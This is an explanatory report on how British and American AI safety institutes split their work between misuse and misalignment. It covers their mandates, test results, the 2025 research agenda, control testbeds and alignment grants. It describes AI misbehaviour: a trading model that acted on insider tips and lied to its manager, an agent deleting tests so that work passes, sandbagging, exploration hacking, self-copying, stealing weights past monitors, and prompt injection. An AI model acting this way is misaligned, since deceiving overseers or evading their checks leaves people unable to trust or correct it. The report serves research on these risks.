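# How government AI safety institutes divide their work between misuse and alignment

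## The institutes and the two kinds of risk

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their dangers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since set up their own. In mid-2026 the British institute, UK AISI, reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, and its American counterpart was smaller. Organisations this small have to choose what their next team will do. The team could test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Or it could study whether models do what people tell them to do, and what would stop one that did not. Both jobs require the same scarce researchers, and often the same brief access to a model before its release.

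### Terms

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model write code to break into a hospital's network. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and operators did not intend. For example, a user might ask an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser) to make a program pass its tests, and the agent might delete the tests instead. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be an agent that copied itself to outside servers and kept running after its operator switched off the original.

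Developers build *safeguards* against misuse, which are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help, such as training a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. *Alignment research* tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to check that they do. Some of it uses one model to help people judge the output of a stronger one. *Control research* tries to limit the harm an AI system can do if alignment fails, for example with a monitor that reads each command an agent issues and blocks the suspicious ones.

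A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, such as how far it gets in a simulated attack on a company network. An *alignment evaluation* measures what a model tends to do unprompted, such as whether an agent with a legitimate task accesses systems its instructions don't cover. A model can do very well at simulated attacks without ever starting one unasked.

### Founding and powers

Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government that began in 2023 with £100 million. Ministers launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set four priorities for early evaluations. One was the help a model could give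 to malicious actors in cyber crime, biology, chemistry and other fields. Another was loss of control, for which testers would examine a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself and adapt to human attempts to intervene. The other two were effects on society, such as bias and manipulation, and the strength of safeguards and security measures.

The department's working definition of AI safety covered both deliberate and accidental harms. It defined AI security separately and far more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems against attackers. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute, using "security" in a much broader sense than the department's definition.

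The American institute dates from the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), placing it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and tying it to an executive order that President Biden had just signed. Its tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers environments for testing "emerging AI risks". The list included neither weapons nor loss of control. A year later the department reported a safety consortium of about 280 members, agreements with leading AI companies on research and testing, and a first completed pre-deployment test (a test of a model before its public release). In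 June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Neither body can compel a company to do anything. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that its institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute's tests depended on access that companies had voluntarily pledged. Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that, as of July 2026, nobody in the US federal government or at the leading developers had a legal duty to act on the centre's findings, and no statute set out its responsibilities. Such an institute can choose its priorities, but it can pursue them only on models that developers agree to share or have already released.

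### What they tested first

At the Bletchley summit, UK AISI showed officials and company representatives a set of demonstrations, which it later described in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Some concerned misuse. With the security firm Trail of Bits, the institute broke a cyber attack into discrete tasks and asked experts how much language models would help a novice with each. The experts judged that the models might help with a limited number of the tasks. With the company Faculty AI, the institute found that basic prompting could immediately get past some models' safeguards. Its own researchers tested a series of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

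Other demonstrations at the same summit concerned loss of control. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, had set up a language model as a share trader for a fictional company. It told the model that insider trading is illegal, pressured it with messages about looming bankruptcy, and then gave it an insider tip. The model bought the stock in 70% of cases, and often denied having inside information when its simulated manager asked. Redwood Research, which works on control, had a strong model write code with deliberate flaws and a weaker model check it. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time. UK AISI cautioned that the demonstrations were meant to show an audience the state of the field, and that the trading case was a single example that couldn't establish how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

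The institute had about two dozen researchers when it published its approach in February 2024. In its plan for pre-deployment testing, it had narrowed misuse to two workstreams, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on offensive cyber capabilities. The plan also covered societal impacts, safeguards and "autonomous systems", a heading that included models copying themselves online, deceiving people and building AI models more capable than themselves.

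UK AISI published the first test results in May, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The institute examined five public models, which it identified only by colour. On more than 600 privately written chemistry and biology questions, most of the models did about as well as people with doctoral training or relevant work experience. The cyber security tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a file or server to find a hidden string of text. The best models solved more than half of the challenges meant for school pupils but made little progress on those meant for university students. When run as agents, two models completed between 20% and 40% of software tasks that would take an expert under an hour, and no model finished a task that would take four hours or more. In the safeguard tests, every model complied with almost every harmful question at least once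 in five attempts under simple attacks.

These were nearly all capability evaluations or tests of safeguards. The agent tasks covered loss of control, but they measured whether a model could act alone for long enough to become hard to supervise, not whether it tended to depart from its instructions. Nine months before it changed its name, the institute, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, described the results as a small portion of the approach it was developing and emphasised "national security-related risks".

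UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI*, published in August 2024, gave a reason beyond convenience for starting with capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting, an idea the institute took from British defence standards. For the models of 2024, the argument could be short. A low score on a capability evaluation was enough, because a model that lacks the ability to slip irreversibly out of human control cannot do so, whatever its tendencies. For a model that has the ability, the developer has the harder task of showing that the model will not use it, or that the measures around the model would hold if it tried. The institute conceded that nobody could yet write a full safety case of this sort, and that researchers disagreed widely even on whether capable models would try to subvert their controls. It planned to sketch partial ones,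 working with Redwood Research on control and with Apollo Research on methods that look inside a model for signs of misalignment. According to its blog, in November the institute also published a template for a misuse question, how to argue that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

The two governments jointly tested models twice before the end of the year. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covered biology, cyber security, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covered the same areas except safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with older reference models. Figures in brackets are the best score by a reference model.

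| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber security challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber security challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

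The numbers are rough, and both institutes called their findings preliminary. In cyber security, o1 beat its rivals on the American challenges but lost to one of them on the British ones. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools, and they had to adapt their set-up to help it recover from errors. The safeguard results were clearer. Each institute found that known methods could routinely get past the version of Sonnet's safeguards it had tested.

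None of the domains in the joint tests was an alignment evaluation, and the closest was software and AI development. In February 2024 the British institute had listed models that can improve other models under autonomous systems, but in the joint tests the institutes gave a more ordinary reason for their interest, saying that engineers use AI tools. Both risks were therefore on the agenda well before either institute changed its name. The misalignment work published in 2023 and 2024 consisted of demonstrations, plans and tests of whether a model could act alone.

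### Where the two risks overlap

Cyber security is the clearest case in which tests can't be sorted into "misuse" and "misalignment". Suppose testers give an agent a foothold in a simulated network, a set of hacking tools and a target, and leave it to work without help. The share of attempts in which it reaches the target estimates both what a criminal could accomplish with the model once past its safeguards and what the model could do alone if it attacked a network against its operators' wishes. UK AISI made the point about agents in general in May 2024, when it wrote that automation brings risks "both from misuse and from inadvertent misalignment".

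One of the Bletchley demonstrations came from METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do. METR had told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched its target and drafted the email, but it failed to set up the email account or finish the fake website. This was a test of misuse, since a person had given the order. The institute presented it under loss of control because it was interested in how little help the agent needed.

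The two risks differ in what has to happen besides the hacking. For misuse, somebody must want to do harm and get past the model's refusals and filters. Tests of safeguards measure how hard that is. For misalignment, the model must start the attack unasked, and the people in charge must fail to notice or stop it. Trained refusals are little protection here because there is no harmful request to refuse, so this risk is the subject of alignment evaluations and control research. A safeguards team can therefore be counted under misuse and an alignment team under misalignment, but a team that tests autonomous hacking belongs under both. Any percentage split that ignores this will depend on where somebody chose to count that team.

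### How to tell what an institute puts first

Outsiders have five kinds of evidence to go on: the text of the mandate, money, staff, grants and published tests.

A mandate shows what a government wanted to be seen asking for, but it seldom ranks those requests. The British founding document listed loss of control alongside misuse without assigning money or staff to either. Spending is a more reliable sign of priorities, but the public figures are usually totals. Neither UK AISI's £66 million nor the roughly $15 million that Transformer reported for CAISI in 2026 is broken down by risk, and a larger total may mean more work of every kind.

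Head counts have the same problem, and team names can also mislead. On its blog, UK AISI applies the label "Red Team" both to a February 2026 post on breaking through safeguards, which is about misuse, and to an April 2026 post on whether models would sabotage safety research, which is about misalignment.

Grants are the easiest of the five to interpret, because the institute announces the programmes and their purposes. But they show what outside work the institute funds, not what its own staff do. Some grant totals include partners' contributions. Grants probably also lean towards subjects that university researchers can study openly, and alignment is easier to study openly than pathogens are.

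Published tests are the most detailed evidence, but they also have the most serious gap, because the institutes withhold some results. From the start, UK AISI kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and said it would publish only some results, with restrictions on anything sensitive for national security. It withheld its biology findings from the reports on both joint tests of 2024, so the biological results in those reports come only from the American institute. The American side has since become less open. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials in June 2026 about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, weeks after an executive order had set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models. Transformer reported the stop as fact, but publication did not stop entirely,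 since NIST's news list includes assessments of Chinese models from later that summer.

Most of the work the institutes withhold is on biology, chemistry and cyber attack, and there is less reason to keep alignment papers secret. A count of publications therefore tends to understate the share of effort that goes to work on misuse, and nobody outside the two governments can say by how much.

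## Britain renames its institute and publishes a research agenda

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute's publications over the next three months devoted far more space to misalignment than its February 2024 plan had, and no longer covered bias. They don't support the view of some news outlets that the new name meant the institute was giving up on the dangers of AI itself in favour of crime and national security.

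### The announcement

In the press release that accompanied the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government announced a criminal misuse team within the institute. The team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and its subjects would include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess the risks of the most advanced models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

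The release does not mention misalignment or loss of control. Its examples of serious risk are chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. Someone who read only the release could fairly have concluded that the institute no longer worked on misalignment.

In his speech, by contrast, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Citing the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he said that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. He said that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic", particularly in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that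 matches people at most mental work.

Ten days later Kyle explained the change again in a written statement to Parliament (Kyle, 2025) and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Both texts put misuse first. They keep the passage about the models themselves but omit the warning of catastrophe and the line about human control. Kyle assigned a new team and a partner ministry to work on crime, but neither to work on misalignment.

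Kyle also maintained that the institute's work was not changing. In an interview that Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and gave chemical, biological and radiological dangers as examples. But he did widen the testing by telling the institute to take a leading role in examining models from any country, whether or not the public could download them. He said Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

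### Reactions

Most of the criticism concerned bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the government risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed, including some it had promised to tackle through the renamed institute. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics. He argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies train their models on, the largest internet platforms would decide that themselves.

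In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain meant to use advanced AI in defence. She warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had described the laboratory's job only as assessing risks, so her reading went beyond the announcement. But the same press release did include a new partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued instead that the institute was already too focused on narrow risks and should have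 become a centre for good practice in using AI.

None of these four objected that the institute was abandoning work on misalignment. Both supporters in the press release had a stake in the matter. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company would keep working with it.

A spokesperson for the technology department answered the critics in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), saying that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". This seems right about freedom of speech, which is absent from UK AISI's February 2024 account of its evaluations, but it is an overstatement about bias, which was the subject of one of the account's three case studies. The institute's researchers invented teenagers with various interests, changed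 their sex or their parents' occupations, and had a model advise them on careers as a friend would. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

Bias was a real part of the AI Security Institute's early work, but the institute was moving away from it before Kyle ruled it out. It wrote in the same document that it would now concentrate on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people believe. In October 2024, still under its old name, it listed its evaluation priorities, and its examples of societal impacts were the manipulation of people's beliefs and the quality of a model's advice.

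Journalists disagreed about what the new name meant for the more extreme risks. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" for cyber security and crime. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) reported that it would monitor fraud and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as well as existential risks. Computing's account lasted until at least July, when UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) described a shift from general safety risks to national security, and by then the institute had published enough to check that account.

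### The plan for technical solutions

The AI Security Institute's March 2025 blog post, *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, covers two dangers, misuse and loss of control. The institute was hiring for a Safeguards Analysis team to work against misuse, and for Control and Alignment teams to work against loss of control.

The post also explains why the institute wanted all three. Control protocols have to withstand a model that is trying to defeat them, which safeguards against misuse are not designed to do. To test a control protocol, researchers set up a stand-in for a misaligned model and see whether it can do damage despite the monitors and human checks around it. The institute expected control to fail beyond some level of capability, because human auditors would no longer be able to judge what the model was doing. For more capable systems, developers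 would have to rely on alignment.

Some threats don't fit neatly under either misuse or alignment. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker is a person misusing AI, but the operator sees an agent that has stopped doing what it was told. The institute gave this problem to the safeguards team.

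The institute also announced that, after a year spent mainly on building evaluations, it would do and fund more research on reducing the risks. Its new Challenge Fund offered academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the money was for work on misuse and on oversight and control.

### The agenda of May 2025

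The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk and the same three kinds of solution. The institute chose risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to work on. It described the agenda as a snapshot of its priorities.

The cyber misuse team studies how much AI helps attackers strike critical infrastructure and commit profitable crime on a larger scale. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated evaluations. Specialists in hacking and AI also tested models together, because quick automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker could do with a model. The team planned to build simulated company networks for AI agents to attack, and to compare unskilled people who had an AI model with others who had only the internet. The team's stated purpose is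 to counter misuse, but its results are also relevant to loss of control.

"Dual-use science" covers models that are highly capable at scientific tasks, and the misuse of those abilities. The institute gave no details of this work.

The criminal misuse team asks which crimes AI would make easier than the internet and the dark web already do. Its first tests measured whether models would comply with criminal requests. With partners in government, the institute wrote questions such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing, and reworded each one many times. A language model then graded every answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests measured only compliance, in single exchanges of text. A model might comply with a fraudster's request but give only advice that a search engine would also have found. The team planned studies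 with human participants to measure how much more help a model gives than existing tools.

The agenda addresses misalignment in its work on autonomous systems. The team wants to know whether models could get around the measures meant to control them, and whether they tend to try. For the first question, it had built 50 tasks that test the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) while doing a legitimate job and without alerting another model monitoring it. The team also planned to test whether a model could slip security flaws into a developer's code past human reviewers and, with the cyber team, whether one could break into a developer's systems and steal weights.

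For the second question, the team planned alignment evaluations, which it called "propensity evaluations", to measure how strongly models tend towards self-preservation, subverting controls or directly trying to cause a catastrophe. Such behaviour may be very rare, so the team would also need new ways of finding it.

The institute was particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do or how it would behave. A model might misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch, or wait until the date indicated that testing was over. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Sandbagging is a form of misalignment, but it would also make tests for misuse unreliable. If a model concealed its knowledge of pathogens during testing, the institute would underestimate how much it could later help an attacker.

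The human influence team studies how well AI can persuade, manipulate or deceive people. In one study, a player acting as a detective has to work out another player's gender from a text conversation, and the other player may have been told to lie. People and an AI system take turns in both roles. The results are relevant to misuse because fraudsters manipulate people. The institute also called these skills a critical link in the chain that leads to loss of control, presumably because a model that wanted to escape supervision might have to deceive its supervisors. The team also studies emotional attachment to chatbots and hidden commercial influence, neither of which requires a criminal or a misaligned model.

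Societal resilience covers the effects of AI spreading through the economy, including excessive reliance on AI, unstable markets where many agents interact, job losses and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Little of this is misuse or misalignment in the usual sense. The institute called it a new activity for 2025, although the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) had already announced a programme on societal resilience.

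Two more teams serve every area. One works on the statistics of testing, and the other tries to get the best performance out of each model, so that a weak result reflects the model and not the testers' setup.

Among the solutions, safeguards mainly address misuse. The team had published AgentHarm, a set of tests in which people ask agents to carry out harmful tasks. Leading models complied surprisingly often, even without tricks to get past their refusals. The team also works on models whose weights anyone can download, which are harder to safeguard because users can train the refusals away.

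The control team works on misalignment, mostly in AI agents used inside the companies that develop them, where a model may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. It built ControlArena, a set of test environments that imitate those workplaces. In each test, an agent has an ordinary job and a secret side task that the control measures have to catch. The team chose four side tasks: stealing model weights, stealing secrets, running unauthorised copies inside the company and sabotaging safety research.

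The team had also sketched a safety case for an agent that must not leak data. The argument depends on three claims: that the testers have drawn out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the control measures work as well in use as in testing, and that the developer has estimated the remaining risk cautiously. If any of these claims is wrong, a good test result is weak evidence of safety.

Alignment is the most theoretical part of the agenda. The day after the agenda appeared, the AI Security Institute's alignment team published a longer account of this part on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The team assumed that no known technical measure is reliable for systems beyond AGI. It chose to work on honesty first, partly because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception and partly because an honest system could help with the rest of alignment research.

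One method the team hoped to improve is debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer and training is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy. A known problem is that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. The team wanted what it calls asymptotic guarantees, proofs that training will produce a system with a stated property given enough good data, time and computing capacity. Even then, the proofs would usually guarantee success only with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Standard theory treats the remaining failures as random, but an advanced model might choose to fail when it matters most. The team admitted it was far from a safety case of this kind. It planned to break the problem into pieces that mathematicians and computer scientists outside the field could work on, and to fund their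 work, which it later did on a larger scale through the Alignment Project.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The table sets the institute's plan of February 2024 beside the agenda of May 2025.

| Subject | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | A workstream under misuse | A separate area, with research on defence as well |
| Chemistry and biology | A workstream under misuse | "Dual-use science", details withheld |
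| Other crime | No workstream | A new team |
| Autonomous systems | Whether models can copy themselves, deceive people or build stronger models | Also whether they can defeat control measures, and whether they tend to try |
| Society | Effects on individuals and society, including a study of bias | Human influence and societal resilience, with no mention of bias |
| Safeguards | Testing how strong they are | Testing and improving them |
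| Control | A partner's demonstration at Bletchley | A team with its own test environments |
| Alignment | A promise of "novel approaches" in a list of future research | A team with a detailed research programme |

The institute's mission statement changed along with its name. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute described its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of "the safety of advanced AI systems". By May 2025, the stated aim was a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI. Either wording covers misuse and misalignment equally well, so the change is weak evidence of the institute's priorities.

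The institute dropped bias from its scope, as Birtwistle and Dudfield complained, and added ordinary crime. But two of the six risk areas in its agenda are still largely about harm to society.

The institute's work on misalignment grew from a phrase in a list to two dedicated teams, contrary to the common claim. It also began to study what models tend to do, in addition to what they can do. The trade association techUK (2025) gave alignment and control their own heading in its summary of the agenda for members. The renaming probably did not cause this growth. The institute was already planning safety cases with Redwood Research and Apollo Research in August 2024, and the March post came too soon after the speech to reflect a new plan.

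The agenda is limited as evidence because it mixes finished work with plans. Many of the misuse tests already existed in May 2025, while the evaluations of whether models are misaligned are listed under future research. Work on misuse also grew at the same time, with a new team, so the agenda can't show which of the two risks received more of the institute's work.

The institute's public staff figures are not broken down by team. According to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. In June 2025, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Manager Alignment* described alignment as a "new team" in a group with safeguards and control. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist who led the institute's research, later wrote in *Reflections on AISI*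 that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit organisation for alignment research.

By July 2026 the structure had changed, and the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team* listed sub-teams for alignment, misuse and control. Two of the three deal with misalignment, but the advertisement doesn't give their sizes, and most of the work on biology and cyber attack happens elsewhere in the institute. A month later the institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* to cover both areas.

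## The Alignment Project and British money for alignment research

The research agenda that the AI Security Institute published in May 2025 left much of the theoretical work on alignment to outside researchers. On 30 July the institute opened a fund for them, the Alignment Project, which supports research on misaligned AI at universities, non-profits and companies around the world. By August 2026 it had awarded over £27 million. The institute's two other grant programmes, which deal mainly with misuse and the resilience of society, total about £9 million at most. But the British government paid for only part of the Alignment Project. A second round, promised for the summer of 2026, had not opened by late October.

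### How the fund works

The fund started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Besides grants, it offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, for experiments that a university could not otherwise afford. Private investors would also fund companies trying to commercialise alignment work, though the government did not say how much they would invest. *The Alignment Project*, the official grant notice, says grants would usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, with larger sums possible.

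The Alignment Project funds alignment and control research, but misuse is outside its scope. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger people's collective security. The Alignment Project told alignment researchers that it had deliberately chosen areas their community underrated. It sorted its questions by discipline so that an economist or a cryptographer could go straight to the relevant ones. Many of the alignment questions concerned debate and related methods, because the institute's own team had worked on those most.

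Applicants submitted an expression of interest by 10 September 2025, and the timetable gave the institute a week to shortlist them. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal and budget with help from a "research sponsor" at the institute, so the institute's staff helped shape the projects as well as choose them. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, successful teams receive their funding monthly in arrears, as they reach agreed milestones.

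UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and the institute announced 60 grants in February 2026. It therefore funded at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those on the shortlist. The successful teams worked in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

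### From a safety case to a research problem

The alignment team starts with a safety case for a system that nobody has built yet. It takes a proposed training method, writes down the argument a developer would have to defend, and looks for steps that nobody can prove. Some of these gaps are problems in an existing field, such as game theory or complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires), so specialists in that field can work on them without first becoming experts on AI safety.

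UK AISI said it worked this way because the usefulness of one piece of alignment research often depends on what others are doing. Researchers who can't see the connections tend to pick problems that are elegant or easy to test, which leaves important gaps open. The team thought people had already identified enough alignment problems for ten times as many theorists to work on.

Its most developed example in 2025 was debate. Suppose a company wants to know whether a very large program is free of security flaws, and nobody has time to read it all. One AI system argues that the program is safe using ten claims, all of which have to be true. A second system picks the claim it considers false. The first system defends that claim with ten smaller ones, the second picks again, and so on. After six rounds, the full argument would contain a million small claims, but the judge has to check only the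 last one picked, so the judge can be much weaker than the debaters.

If the program has a flaw, at least one claim at each level is false. An opponent that knows which claims are false can lead the judge to the mistake, so a system that lies should lose.

To rely on this method, a developer would have to defend four claims:

- the game rewards correct answers when both sides play it well;
- training has taught the systems to play it well;
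- the systems will behave much the same way in use as in training;
- it is safe enough for the answers to be correct most of the time.

#### Does the game reward correct answers?

Experiments with people revealed debate's known weakness, that a false argument can take far longer to refute than to make. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, described the experiments in 2026 to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. At OpenAI, Irving had hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. Barnes found several ways a dishonest debater could win and fixed them by changing the rules, but then she found one she could not fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake, and neither debater knew where it was. The honest debater could only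 say that something was wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who really knew of a mistake could point to it.

In the program example, an opponent who knows that one of the million claims is false, but doesn't know which one, has a one in a million chance of reaching it by guessing at each round. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It undermines the basic promise of debate, because the judge sees the same thing whether an argument is sound or has a well-hidden flaw.

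The institute based its safety case on a newer version, prover-estimator debate, which was still unfinished in May 2025. The second system, the estimator, gives every claim a probability of being true, and the first system, the prover, can dispute any estimate. If an argument has 1,000 claims that must all hold, an estimator that puts each one at 99.9% and treats them as independent puts the whole argument at 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a dishonest prover no longer wins just because the estimator can't find the false claim.

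But an honest prover with an argument of the same shape would also end up at 37%, because the difference between 99.9% and 100% is too small to win a challenge over. The honest prover therefore has to find an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the individual probabilities change a little, a property the team calls stability. The team expected most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point, and asked complexity theorists whether an unstable argument can be made stable, as they have shown for some other kinds of computation. Another problem was that the unpublished proof required the prover to estimate probabilities accurately to know which claim to dispute.

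The human judge is another weak point, because people make systematic mistakes on some subjects and a clever system might learn which ones. The team proposed assuming that human answers are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors in that fraction could reverse the result and, if so, report the result as uncertain. This is still a large assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming their mistakes are random.

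#### Has training worked, and will it last?

Even a perfect game is useless if training never finds the winning strategy. One cause could be "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids certain behaviour because training would reward it and make it a habit. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. Existing mathematical guarantees that training ends near the best solution are of limited help because they require convex problems, roughly those where every downhill path leads to the same lowest point, and training a neural network is not such a problem. The team hoped for more from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that fits neural networks better, and from methods that look inside a model.

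A system that was honest in training might also face situations in use that training never covered. A developer can keep training it while people use it, but it may give some dishonest answers before the training corrects them. That is tolerable in a shopping assistant but not where a single answer could cause a disaster. The team therefore wanted ways to search for inputs that make a trained model behave badly. It had already published on this problem and considered it a good one for others to work on, because progress wouldn't require a complete understanding of how the model works.

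The last of the four claims, that being right most of the time is enough, fails if a model can choose when to be wrong. A model might also do harm without giving any wrong answers. A request for code has many valid answers, and a model could choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack or hides a message to another copy of itself. The team asked for methods that make a model choose at random among the valid answers, an approach it called "unexploitable search".

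#### How much of this can anyone test?

Some of it can be tested on current models. In a method called sandwiching, researchers pair a person with a model and see whether together they can match a more expert person. In another test, one group trains bad goals into a model, and a second group applies an alignment method without knowing what the first group did. The researchers then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. But the team warned that models may be unusually easy to align on tasks that people can easily check, so good results on those tasks could be misleading.

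A year later Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution. He also said that models could manage only a few turns of this kind of reasoning before their accuracy fell, whereas people can debate for hours. If so, experiments with mid-2026 models are weak evidence of how a far more capable system would debate. Irving has worked on debate for years, so his assessment is more telling than a critic's would be.

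When the alignment team published its agenda, one commenter on the Alignment Forum did not expect debate to work at all but thought that solving many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. A team member agreed that it was important for this work to be useful even if debate failed. This is a fair defence of the institute's method, since knowing how to find the inputs that trigger bad behaviour would help with almost any way of training a model. The defence applies to less of the work on prover-estimator debate itself.

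### Three of the grants

UK AISI described three of the 60 projects to show how varied the projects were, so these three may not be typical. Each relates in some way to the gaps above, though none is about debate.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks the source and reliability of information from the web, so that the model can tell facts from opinions and is less likely to pick up bad behaviour from what people write. Another part has one component that proposes hypotheses and a second that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, which helps only if the text reflects how the components really reach their conclusions. LawZero also trains the checking component to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own aims) as possible, to reduce the risk of deception.

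The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work with colleagues on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design studies rules under which people who follow their own interests still produce a good result, and information design studies who should know what. The project will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. It will also study memory, because developers can make an AI system forget, which employers cannot do with their staff. For example, a system that remembers nothing between tasks would be less able to carry out a plan that depends on several of them.

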